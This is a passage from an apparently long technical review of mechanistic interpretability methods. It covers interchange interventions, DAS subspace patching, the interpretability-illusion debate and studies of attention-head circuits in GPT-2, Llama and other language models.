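Mueller and colleagues built these variables into MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They repeated the experiment on their own IOI sentences and fitted a linear formula of the kind above, which became the algorithm. The algorithm compares the identity and position with those in the prompt, reverses the sign of any that don't match, and returns a predicted logit difference. The source prompts reverse the identity, the position or both.

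A method entered in the benchmark has to find separate parts of the four heads' outputs for the two variables. The score is the mean squared error between the algorithm's predicted logit difference and the network's, so lower is better:

| Method | Position | Identity |
|---|---|---|
| Learned directions (DAS) | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Selected single dimensions | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Selected principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
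| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

DAS (distributed alignment search) had the lowest error for both variables, though for position it beat selecting single dimensions by only 0.02. It was also the most consistent method across the benchmark's other tasks. Mueller and colleagues do not find this surprising, because DAS is the only one of their methods that learns its directions from the proposed algorithm. Features from sparse autoencoders, which they tested on other tasks, did no better than the activation's ordinary dimensions.

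Of all the ways to assign whole heads to variables, the best gave position to L7H3, L7H9 and L8H6, and identity to L8H10. This is some evidence that different heads carry different variables, but weak evidence that L8H10 is "the identity head". Swapping parts of heads instead of whole ones lowered the error for identity from 2.82 to 2.08, which suggests that identity and position are mixed within heads.

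The absolute fit is also loose. A mean squared error of 2.20 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5, on a logit difference that averages around 3.5 for GPT-2 small. Part of the error is unrelated to the heads, because the algorithm predicts the same logit difference for every sentence with the same two values, while the real one varies with the names and the wording. The scores therefore show which method separates the variables best, but not how completely any method does so.

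Whole-activation swaps have the same difficulty in other tasks. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues proposed that a model finds the position of the right option and then retrieves its letter. Their source prompts changed both the position of the right option and the letters, so that each variable predicted a different answer. For the position variable in Gemma-2 2B, swapping the whole residual stream vector at one token had an average accuracy of 44 per cent across layers, compared with 77 per cent for swapping directions learned by DAS.

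### Swapping the answer and swapping the pointer

The choice of variable affects how much an interchange test can reveal. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, retrained GPT-2 small while repeatedly cutting the least important connections, so that IOI came to depend on a smaller circuit. The result had 24 heads. A circuit with the same accuracy in the original weights needed 61. Senthil Kumar then ran the same interchange interventions on both circuits and on the full, unmodified model, with 200 prompt pairs for each of three training seeds:

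| Heads swapped | Condensed circuit | Circuit in the original weights | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.930 | 0.735 | 0.645 |
| Random heads | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The name mover swap succeeds almost every time in all three columns. Name movers write the answer, and every algorithm for the task produces an answer, so a successful swap is little evidence of how the model found it. The S-inhibition swap tests an intermediate step that only some algorithms have, and its results differ clearly across the three columns.

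The score of 0.645 does not mean that the proposed algorithm describes 64.5 per cent of GPT-2 small. In the unmodified model, every route around the S-inhibition heads still carries information from the base prompt and can preserve the original answer. In the circuits, the cut connections carry values from a corrupted prompt, so a smaller circuit has fewer routes that could preserve that answer, which may explain some of the condensed circuit's advantage. Senthil Kumar tried to control for size by cutting the larger circuit to the same number of connections, but it then performed at chance in two of three seeds. In the third seed, the condensed circuit scored 0.965 and the other 0.845. Retraining could also have changed the mechanism, so 0.930 is a result about the retrained model.

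The random heads show that a successful swap isn't just a result of disturbing the model. Senthil Kumar also ran a sham test, which applied the hypothesis to a task for which nobody has published the roles of the heads. It scored between 0.00 and 0.01, which shows that on these pairs a head without the variable scores close to zero rather than 50 per cent.

### Controls for what the swap carries over

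A random-head control shows that the location matters, but not that the swapped activation carries the proposed variable rather than something else that differs between the prompts. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* adds a control for this. The models saw examples of three-word patterns, such as "cup tree cup" (ABA) or "cup tree tree" (ABB), and had to complete a new one. In the proposed circuit, one group of heads carries the abstract rule, and a later group of retrieval heads fetches the right word.

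The experiment copied the rule heads' outputs from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one. In the matched condition, the single example and the unfinished pattern also appeared in the source prompt. In the shuffled condition, the source prompt followed the same rule but shared no words with the target. Any improvement from the shuffled prompt must come from information that doesn't depend on particular words. The accuracies for ABA were:

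| Model | No patch | Matched words | Shuffled words | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 30.0% |

In Llama, the whole improvement remained after the words changed. In Gemma, 69 per cent of it remained, and in Qwen 52 per cent, so the heads in those models seem to carry information about the particular words as well. Random heads outside the circuit fell far short of these gains in Gemma and Qwen. In Llama they raised accuracy by 7 points, so some of the 23.5-point gain there may not be specific to the rule heads.

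A ten-example prompt could also help just by making the model more confident. To rule this out, the study used target prompts that contained only the first two words of a pattern, with no examples. It patched Gemma's rule heads and retrieval heads together. With an ABA source, the model repeated the first word in 56 per cent of cases, against 1 per cent without the patch. With an ABB source, it repeated the second word in 73 per cent, against 8 per cent. The target prompt was the same for both sources, so the difference must come from the patched heads. Patching random heads produced almost no gain. Patching only the retrieval heads gave 18 per cent for ABA and 43 per cent for ABB, so most of the ABA gain depended on also patching the rule heads.

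These controls support the claim that the rule heads, as a group, transmit something more abstract than the words, but they don't establish that it is a rule. In this task, ABA always means "copy the first word of the unfinished pattern" and ABB always means "copy the second". Heads that transmitted only a pointer to one of those two positions would therefore pass every test above. The S-inhibition heads similarly transmit a position rather than the answer.

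### Several algorithms can fit the same interventions

One objection to interchange tests is that passing them does not single out one algorithm. For example, XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. A network could compute "A or B" and "A and B", then check that the first is true and the second is false. It could also compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then check whether either is true. The two algorithms give the same answers using different intermediate variables, so one would expect an interchange test to tell them apart.

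Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that perfect interchange intervention accuracy may not establish which algorithm a network computes or where it carries the variables. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, small enough to try every group of neurons as the location of each variable. They tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 placements with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. When they repeated the search with other networks and logic gates, fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect placement. The median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

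Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies, including the pragmatic one that an explanation need not be unique if it lets a researcher predict and control the model. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants to change the model's answers, but it helps less in showing that a head carries one variable and not another, because two incompatible explanations can be equally useful for control.

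Another reply is to demand more than interchange accuracy. Full causal abstraction would also require the algorithm to account for the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. Méloux and colleagues also suggest combining several kinds of evidence, which the account of the S-inhibition heads does to some extent. Path patching identified the heads' route to the name movers, their attention patterns show where they read, and the swaps show what they transmit. Each result rules out algorithms that are consistent with the other two.

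It is also unclear how far the finding applies to attention heads. The networks were tiny and had no attention, and searching every group of neurons gives far more chances to find a match than naming one head in advance and swapping its whole output. Training a network on several gates at once, up to about four, also reduced the number of explanations, so language models might have fewer because they learn many tasks. But larger networks had more explanations, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

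To decide between two specific algorithms, a researcher can look for prompt pairs on which they predict different outputs. Moving the name "John" to another position created such a pair, because it distinguished a pointer to the answer from the answer itself. This test can rule out only algorithms that someone has already proposed.

### Different algorithms on different inputs

A model might also use one algorithm for some inputs and another for the rest. An accuracy of 70 per cent could then mean that the hypothesis is right for most inputs, or that it is misleading everywhere and often matches by accident. Pîslar and colleagues raised this problem after looking at the middle layers of their addition model. In these layers, the hypothesis that the model had added the first two numbers but not yet the third was more accurate than the hypotheses about other partial sums, but it was not fully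 accurate in any layer.

They address this by combining algorithms and assigning each input to the one that fits it. They first test every pair of inputs under every candidate algorithm. For each candidate, they then collect the largest group of inputs they can whose interchange accuracy stays above a chosen threshold. They keep the largest group across all candidates, remove its inputs and repeat with the rest. Inputs that fit no candidate go to a trivial algorithm that leaves the intermediate steps unspecified. The share of inputs outside this trivial group measures the strength of the explanation.

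For the logical expressions, no single algorithm covered more than about half of the inputs with perfect accuracy. One combination of two covered 75 per cent, and another covered 88 per cent. In the addition task, combinations also covered more inputs than single algorithms when the required accuracy was 90 per cent or higher.

Grouping inputs by algorithm makes partial accuracy easier to interpret, because it replaces "70 per cent accurate overall" with a list of the inputs on which an algorithm works. But the method forms the groups based on which swaps succeed, so high accuracy within a group partly reflects that selection. A stronger result would be a rule, stated in advance, for which algorithm works on which inputs. For example, a researcher could predict that a head in the IOI circuit transmits position in one sentence template but not in another, and then test the prediction on new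 sentences.

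## Patching part of a head's output

An S-inhibition head's output seems to mix two variables, the identity of the repeated name and its position, and patching the whole output swaps both. A subspace patch replaces only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions, so it can swap one variable without the other. The result depends on the choice of directions, and a badly chosen direction can change the model's answer through a route that the model does not normally use.

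### The formula

A subspace patch combines two activations of the same component, one from the base prompt and one from the source prompt:

```
patched = base + sum over k of ( v_k · source − v_k · base ) v_k
```

The vectors v_k are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. After the patch, the activation has the source's value along each v_k and the base's value along every direction perpendicular to all of them. If there are as many directions as the activation has dimensions, this is an ordinary patch.

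Suppose a head writes two numbers, position + identity and position − identity, where each variable is either 1 or −1. On the base prompt both variables are 1, so the head writes (2, 0). On the source prompt both are −1, so it writes (−2, 0). Replacing the first number changes both variables, and replacing the second changes neither. Patching along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, gives (0, −2), which is what the head writes when position is −1 and identity is 1. This patch changes position but not identity, even though neither number encodes position by itself.

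Many interpretability researchers expect variables to be stored like this, along directions that need not match any single neuron. They call this the linear representation hypothesis. A researcher who accepts it still has to find the right direction among infinitely many.

### How distributed alignment search finds directions

Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023 to learn the directions by training:

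1. Choose a component, a token position and the number of directions.
2. Run interchange interventions on pairs of prompts, but patch only along the current directions.
3. Adjust the directions by gradient descent so that the answer that the proposed algorithm predicts becomes more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. Test the final directions on new prompts, usually by interchange intervention accuracy.

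In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used DAS to look for a subspace in GPT-2 small that encodes the position of the repeated name. They trained the subspace to maximize the logit difference after the patch when the two prompts had the names in the same order, and to minimize it when the order differed.

This objective depends only on the model's output. A direction can satisfy it without carrying the variable when the model runs normally.

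### An illusion in two dimensions

Makelov and colleagues describe how that can happen. An activation might have two coordinates, x and y. x is 1 or −1 depending on the variable, but no later component uses it. y determines the output but is 0 on every prompt. The base activation is (−1, 0) and the source activation is (1, 0).

| Part replaced | Patched activation | Output (equal to y) |
|---|---|---|
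| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| x | (1, 0) | 0 |
| y | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The two activations differ by (2, 0). The component of that difference along the diagonal is (1, 1), which the patch adds to the base. Patching in the other direction, from (−1, 0) into (1, 0), gives (0, −1). The output therefore follows the source's value of the variable every time, as if the patch had found where the network stores it. But the unpatched network outputs 0 for every value of the variable.

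Makelov and colleagues call x causally disconnected and y dormant. Patching along the diagonal turns a difference in x into a change in y. The patched activation also lies outside the range the network produces by itself.

Makelov and colleagues expect an illusory direction in most MLPs that lie between two components that pass information through the residual stream, for two reasons. First, some directions of neuron activity track the variable without affecting the MLP's output. In GPT-2 small, each MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden neurons to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on what the MLP writes. Some of these will still track the variable, because the MLP reads the residual stream, where the variable is present. Second, other directions would write the variable's signal if they became active, even in an MLP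 that never writes it on these prompts.

### Where the illusion appeared in GPT-2 small

They tested this at the last token of IOI prompts, in layer 8, after the S-inhibition heads and before the name movers. Each pair of prompts contained the same names in a different order, such as "Mary and John ... John" and "John and Mary ... John". A successful patch makes the model prefer "John", the wrong name. The effect is the share of the logit difference that the patch removes. At 100 per cent the two names have equal logits, and above that the model prefers "John".

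| Place | What the patch replaces | Logit difference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | Everything | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP neurons | Direction learned by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP neurons | That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP neurons | Only the disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream | Everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |
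| Residual stream | Direction learned by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream | The part that the name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream | Only the part they do not read | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Swapping the whole MLP slightly helps the model choose the right name, but swapping one direction inside it removes nearly half of the logit difference. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminates most of that effect, even though that part can't affect the output by itself. This matches the two-dimensional example, except that the dormant part isn't perfectly dormant. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the search can succeed even if the MLP has learned nothing about names.

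The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Makelov and colleagues found no direction after layer 8 that leaves every later component unaffected, so they used the three name movers' queries as a stand-in for the relevant later components. These queries read a 192-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. The learned direction had 91 per cent of its length in that subspace, compared with about half for a random direction. It was also close to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, with a cosine similarity of 0.78 (1 would mean the same direction, and random directions score about 0.03). The S-inhibition heads write to the learned direction, as the account of the circuit predicts.

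Their experiments suggest several tests for anyone who finds a direction by training:

- Patch the whole component. If this does nothing while the direction has a large effect, the direction is suspect.
- Remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch along what remains.
- Compare how much natural activations vary along the disconnected part and along the rest.
- Find out which components write to the direction and which read from it.
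- Where possible, search the residual stream instead of a single component. Everything earlier layers have written at that token is in the stream, so no signal can bypass the patch there.

Factual recall in GPT-2 XL gave a similar result. Patching along directions that DAS found in MLPs made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with another landmark's city, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of each direction or patched the whole MLP. They also showed that such a patch is closely related to a small edit of the MLP's output matrix. This may explain why other researchers could edit a fact in layers that did not seem to store it.

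### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that the phenomenon is common but regard it as a fact about how networks represent information rather than an illusion.

Their main argument concerns the definition. They formalise the illusion as a large gap between the effect of a direction and the effect of its connected part alone, and then show that an obviously good direction can have such a gap. The example is a small network that Makelov and colleagues built themselves. It copies its input x through three hidden units:

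```
hidden units: ( x, 0, x )
output:       0 · h1 + 2 · h2 + 1 · h3 = x
```

The output depends only on the part of an activation along the output weights, (0, 2, 1). The direction of h3, (0, 0, 1), splits into a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). If x is 1 and the source value is 5, patching h3 raises the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with the connected part alone raises it only to 1.8, a fifth of the full change. The h3 direction therefore counts as illusory, even though everyone agrees that it carries the signal.

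This result depends on the length of the connected part. The formula for a subspace patch requires directions of length 1, but the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter than that. Stretching it to length 1 changes the answer, as does applying both versions to the diagonal direction that Makelov and colleagues consider illusory, (1, 1, 0)/√2:

| Direction | Output after patching it | Connected part at its original length | Connected part at length 1 |
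|---|---|---|---|
| h3 | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Diagonal of h1 and h2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

At the original length, the illusory direction loses less of its effect than the genuine one. At length 1, both directions pass, because the only connected direction in this network is (0, 2, 1) and the network's activations vary along it. The test fails to separate them at either length. Wu and colleagues are right that this test can't define a good direction, although their calculation overstates how badly h3 fails it.

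They also explain why good directions usually have a disconnected part. Real inputs produce activations in only part of the activation space, and nothing in training makes that region perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore. A direction that closely follows the variation in these activations therefore tends to include some of those ignored directions.

Their other objections concern the experiments:

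- The IOI direction in the MLP changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, in a model that solves 91.6 per cent of the prompts. Wu and colleagues, who report accuracies of about 85 per cent in their study of the language model Alpaca, would call this a failure to find any structure.
- The share of logit difference removed can be misleading. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the logit difference without changing any behaviour.
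- Comparing how activations vary along two directions is only correlational.
- In the factual recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction can succeed by making the model return the source prompt's answer, which tells a researcher nothing about how the model recalls facts.

The last objection is convincing for factual recall, but it doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, where the test prompts used different names, objects, places and sentence templates. The IOI case also differs from the example with probabilities near 0.5. Its average logit difference was about 3.5, so removing 46.7 per cent probably means a change of more than one unit. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is substantial for one component in a circuit where several contribute, since three such components together would reliably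 change the answer.

### What remains in dispute

The two groups agree on the main measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search and found that swapping the learned direction gave the predicted answer on about 4 per cent of pairs in the MLP and 70 per cent in the residual stream. The groups disagree about whether a route that is active only under a patch belongs in an explanation of the model. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported example of such a route as evidence of hidden causal structure, while Makelov and colleagues want to know what the model uses when it runs normally.

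Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no definition of the true explanation. Their two-dimensional case can also be described consistently by saying that the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1) both carry the variable and their effects on the output cancel. In this description, patching along one diagonal reveals a real contribution that the other normally hides. They find this unlikely in GPT-2 small because the search also succeeds with random weights, and because such exact cancellation would have to occur in one MLP after another. They also assume that heads and MLPs are the right units of explanation. If a researcher treated a head and a later MLP as one unit, rotating their combined activations could make the illusory direction look like the meaningful one.

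The whole-component patch is more relevant evidence of what a component normally contributes. On these prompts, the MLP's ordinary response to a change of position slightly favours the right name, so the learned direction doesn't show that the MLP passes the position to the name movers. The direction shows that a suitable change to the MLP's activity could pass on a different position, which may matter to someone who wants to control the model.

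### Why the search must be limited

DAS allows only rotations of the activation space, so each variable has to lie along straight directions. A researcher could instead transform the activation with any reversible function, including a curved one, swap some of the new coordinates, and transform the result back. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under mild assumptions, unrestricted maps of this kind can align any network with any algorithm, so a successful alignment is uninformative.

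Suppose, for example, that a network adding two-digit numbers has a different activation for every prompt but stores no carry. A flexible enough map can still convert the activation for 17 + 75 into one that makes the network output 82, the answer the algorithm gives when the carry is set to 0. The intervention succeeds because the arithmetic is built into the map. Sutter and colleagues also reported perfect interchange accuracy on IOI for language models with random weights.

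Requiring straight directions removes much of this freedom, but is itself an assumption about how networks store information. It is also an incomplete safeguard, because Makelov and colleagues' search in the MLP with random weights succeeded with a single straight direction. Running the same search on an untrained network or component is therefore a useful control for linear methods too.

### Ignored directions in a single head

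DAS has fewer disconnected directions available to it in an attention head than in an MLP. In GPT-2 small, a head's output matrix maps a vector of 64 numbers to 768 dimensions. This mapping usually loses no information, so any change to the 64 numbers changes what the head writes to the residual stream. A disconnected direction in a head must therefore be one that later components do not use.

Directions that affect no later component are probably rare, since Makelov and colleagues found none after layer 8. But a direction can affect later components without affecting the measured output. With the final normalisation held fixed, a head's direct effect on the logit difference is a single dot product, so at least 63 of the 64 independent directions the head can write can be chosen to have no direct effect on that difference. If one of these directions tracks the position of a name, and later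 components make little use of it for the task, a search could combine it with a dormant direction that raises the logit of "Mary". The illusion is therefore possible in a head, though there is less opportunity for it.

Two more patches help detect it. The first replaces the head's whole output, as with the MLP. A null result from this patch doesn't necessarily mean the head has no effect, because its effects can cancel out, as in the earlier name-mover example.

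The other patch replaces everything except the chosen subspace. If the subspace carries the variable, this patch should do little. In the two-dimensional illusion, the chosen subspace is the diagonal (1, 1), so the remainder is the diagonal (1, −1). Patching the remainder gives (0, −1), which changes the output as much as the subspace patch does, but in the opposite direction. An effect from the remainder is therefore a warning that the subspace patch has separated two parts that normally cancel.

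### A decision subspace in one head of Llama-3

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, applied both kinds of patch to a single head. They gave language models factual questions with four options, each in two versions, one with a neutral sentence and one with a persuasive passage for a wrong option. For the questions where the passage made the model switch to that option, they restored one component at a time to its value from the neutral prompt.

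In Llama-3, restoring the whole output of head L17H24 raised the probability of the correct option by 47.28 percentage points on average. Restoring only its attention pattern raised it by 42.10 points, so most of the effect comes from where the head attends. Persuasion shifts the head's attention to a different option, which the head then copies.

Sun and colleagues looked for the relevant part of the output using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Three directions accounted for 84.54 per cent of the variance. The outputs formed four clusters within these directions, one per option, near the corners of a tetrahedron. When persuasion succeeded, the head's output moved from the correct option's corner to the corner of the option the passage favoured. Patching within these three directions restored much of the correct answer's probability, while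 patching everything perpendicular to them had small effects.

This is good evidence that the subspace carries the head's choice of option, because patching the whole head has a large effect, patching the subspace reproduces much of it, and patching the remainder does little. Sun and colleagues also reduced the risk of an illusion by choosing the directions with principal component analysis, which ignores the model's answers and selects directions along which the activations already vary. In the two-dimensional example, it would select x, and patching x has no effect. However, the study covers only multiple-choice tasks, and a head that chooses among four letters may be simpler than one that carries several variables through a sentence.

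They also found a single direction in the options' representations whose value largely determines which option the head attends to. Adding a multiple of this direction to the head's key for an option made the model choose that option more often, while adding random perpendicular vectors had negligible effects.

### Narrow channels between the IOI heads

The persuasion study found its subspace in the head's activations. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for similar subspaces in the weights. In GPT-2 small, the product of a head's value and output matrices can be written as a sum of 64 simple matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. This is the singular value decomposition. Merullo and colleagues then measured how strongly each of these components connects to a later head:

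```
composition score = size( W1 W2 ) / ( size( W1 ) · size( W2 ) )
```

W1 is the matrix the earlier head writes with, and W2 is the matrix the later head reads with. The size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A high score means the later head reads from the directions the earlier head writes to.

The scores for whole heads were noisy and often no higher for heads known to communicate than for random ones, but the scores for single components were much clearer. One component of L8H6 connects to the queries of the name mover L9H9 more strongly than the head's other 63 components do, by five standard deviations. The other S-inhibition heads also have one or two dominant components. The duplicate token head L3H0 connects to the values of the S-inhibition heads mainly through two components. Merullo and colleagues found no similarly dominant components connecting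 a previous token head to the keys of an induction head in the same circuit.

They tested the channels by removing components from the weights and measuring L9H9's attention to the right name minus its attention to the repeated one. Removing the best-connected component of a single S-inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7 to 14 per cent, though the effect was weak for L7H3. When they kept only the best-connected component in each of the four heads, the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept only each head's largest component, it fell to 0.04. The direction in which a head writes most strongly is therefore not necessarily the one that matters for a given later head that reads its output.

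They also replaced the whole output of L8H10 with a vector along its channel. The vector's sign and size determined whether L9H9 avoided the first or the second name, regardless of what the names were. Because the vector came from the weights, it contained no information about the names in the sentence. This supports the claim that the channel carries a name's position, and it separates position from identity more cleanly than swaps between prompts can.

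To address the concern about illusions, Merullo and colleagues patched the channels between matched IOI prompts, which removed 97.5 per cent of the logit difference and changed 35 per cent of answers. They compare this with patching the whole MLP, which scored −8 and 0 per cent on the same measures. The illusory direction in the MLP is a more demanding comparison, at 46.7 and 4.2 per cent, and the channels exceed that too. The patch covered channels from several heads, so it does not show that any one head's channel is enough on its own.

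The same channels matter outside IOI. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, then a shuffled copy with one object missing, and asked for the missing one. With three objects, setting the channels of three S-inhibition heads to suitable values raised accuracy from 64 to 86 per cent. With about ten objects or more, the regions of channel space that selected each object became small and fragmented. The space seems to index positions, but only a limited number of them.

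### Signals that cause a head to attend

ACC++, a method by Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traces such channels on individual prompts. It starts from one head attending to one token and breaks the attention score, before the softmax, into a sum:

```
score = sum over k of ( current token · u_k ) · s_k · ( v_k · attended token )
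```

The directions u_k and v_k and the strengths s_k come from a singular value decomposition of the head's combined query and key matrix. Each token's representation is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so each pair of an earlier component and a direction contributes separately. Franco and colleagues call each of these contributions a candidate signal. They rank the candidates by estimated effect on the attention weight, then remove them in order until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals explain why the head attended where it did. Repeating the procedure for the heads that produced them gives a circuit, using one run of the model and no second prompt.

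Most of the signals in their circuits used a single direction. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuits averaged 154 connections, compared with 639 for the earlier version of the method. The signals also varied with the prompt. In GPT-2 small, name order strongly affected the circuit, and some heads received different signals in different groups of prompts. When the researchers ran the task in several languages, the models reused many of the same components but often sent language-specific signals between them. A direction learned from a mixture of prompts could therefore blend several signals that one head uses on different prompts.

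ACC++ selects signals by their effect on an attention weight rather than on the model's answer, so a signal can be essential to where a head attends even if that head hardly affects the output. Franco and colleagues report that removing selected signals often had a measurable effect on IOI performance, but the method's main guarantee is about attention. Because the signals arriving at a head are small parts of earlier heads' outputs, ACC++ is best suited to suggesting directions to test with a subspace patch.

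### Searching one head for the position

Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the heads of layer 8 one at a time, looking for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name. For every head, including the S-inhibition heads L8H6 and L8H10, swapping the learned direction gave the predicted answer on about 0 per cent of pairs. The figure was less than 20 per cent for those two heads together and about 48 per cent for the layer's combined attention output. They conclude that the position is spread over many heads.

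The zeros are weaker evidence about the individual heads, because interchange accuracy misses any effect too small to change the answer. Merullo and colleagues removed one component of L8H6 and measured an effect on L9H9's attention, so L8H6 does send part of the signal. Reporting how much patching each head's learned direction changes the logit difference would distinguish heads that carry a little of the position information from heads that carry none.

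## When several heads compute one variable

Wu and colleagues concluded that the position of the repeated name is spread over many heads. If so, each head may hold a full copy of this variable, each may add part of the evidence for it, or the variable may exist only in the combination of their outputs. Patching heads one at a time can fail to distinguish these cases.

### Copies, partial evidence and combinations

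Suppose a prompt mentions two objects, each red or blue, and a model has to answer whether the colours match. The logit difference between "yes" and "no" is 4 if they match and 0 if they don't. Two heads, A and B, supply the information in one of three ways:

- Copies: each head writes whether the colours match, and a later layer needs only one of the two reports.
- Partial evidence: each head detects a different sign of a match, and each sign adds 2 to the logit difference.
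- Combination: A writes the colour of the first object and B writes the colour of the second. A later layer compares them.

The clean prompt has two red objects. Each cell gives the drop in logit difference from patching A alone, B alone and both together:

| Arrangement | Source prompt with one blue object | Source prompt with two blue objects |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Partial evidence | 2, 2, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
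| Combination | 2, 2, 4 | 4, 4, 0 |

The first column averages over source prompts, half with the blue object first and half with it second. In the combination case, patching A has an effect of 4 if the first object is blue and 0 if the second one is, so the average is 2. Partial evidence and combination then give the same scores, and the cross-interaction is zero in both.

A source prompt with two blue objects distinguishes the two cases. Its colours still match, so a patch that transfers only "match" changes nothing. If the model combines the heads' outputs, patching A alone creates a mismatch between a blue first object and a red second one, and patching B as well removes it. To find out whether heads combine their outputs, a researcher therefore needs source prompts that keep the variable's value but change the inputs from which the model computes it.

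### Partial evidence in factual recall

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found partial evidence of this kind in the language model Pythia-2.8b. Given the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the logits of its attributes, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads attend to "country of" and raise the logits of many countries, including "Italy" and "Spain". Mixed heads do both, and MLPs also raise the logits of many countries. "Italy" ends up with the highest logit because all of these components raise it.

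Suppose a subject head adds 2 to "Italy" and "Rome", and a relation head adds 2 to "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has 4 and the other two have 2 each. Removing either one of the heads leaves "Italy" tied with a wrong answer.

Ordinary patching can miss half of this mechanism. If the corrupted prompt replaces the Colosseum with the Eiffel Tower, the relation head still reads "country of" and writes the same vector, so patching it has no effect. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the top few relation heads, performance did not fall on average, and they concluded that these heads do not depend on the subject. Measuring the logit difference between "Italy" and "Spain" would also hide the relation head's contribution, because the head raises both logits. Chughtai and colleagues make a similar criticism of the IOI analysis, which explains how GPT-2 small picks the right name but not how it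 determines that a name should come next.

The subject heads also write attributes that are irrelevant to the question. When the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country, a subject head still raises the logit of "basketball". This supports the additive account, since we wouldn't expect this from a head that had already combined the subject with the question. However, the evidence comes mainly from direct logit attribution, so it leaves out most of the heads' mediated effects.

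### Groups of heads behind answer biases

In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (October 2026), Gupta, Zhang and Jin patched attention heads jointly in several model families. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly, added one of four kinds of cue for a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", and kept the cases in which the model switched to that option. They then replaced heads' outputs at the last token with the same heads' outputs from the prompt without the cue, and counted how often the model returned to the right answer.

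They ranked the heads by how many switches each one reversed alone, then patched the highest-ranked heads together, mostly on cases they had not used for the ranking:

| Model | Switches reversed by 8 heads | Switches reversed by 16 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

Random sets of 8 heads reversed 2 to 5 per cent on average and random sets of 16 reversed 3 to 8 per cent, so the selected heads matter. The second eight selected heads add almost nothing in Llama, while in Qwen-2.5-14B even all 16 leave 42 per cent of the switches in place. The two Qwen models differ more from each other than the smaller one does from Llama, so model family alone doesn't explain the spread. Eight heads are also a smaller share of a larger model's heads.

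In four of five models, Gupta and colleagues searched 40 to 50 heads for the one whose mean ablation most reduced the switching, and the best head reduced it by at most 0.01 more than a random head. This could mean that the heads hold copies of the same variable, but the result could be the same if each head held only part of the evidence, because the measure has a threshold. Suppose a cue lowers the right answer's advantage from 2 to −1, and each of eight heads carries 0.3 of the drop. Restoring one head raises the advantage to −0.7, which doesn't reverse the switch, so the head scores 0. Restoring any four raises it to 0.2, which does reverse the switch, so the four score 100 per cent, even though every head contributes the same amount and the contributions add up.

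The same heads serve several types of cue. When Gupta and colleagues chose the eight heads without using one type of cue, the heads still reversed 81 to 98 per cent of that type's switches in Llama and 60 to 75 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. They matter much less outside multiple choice. On open questions, the circuit heads reversed 15.6 per cent of switches in the smaller Gemma-2-2b and 7.1 per cent in Llama, where the best random set of heads reversed 5.4 per cent.

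### Attention superposition

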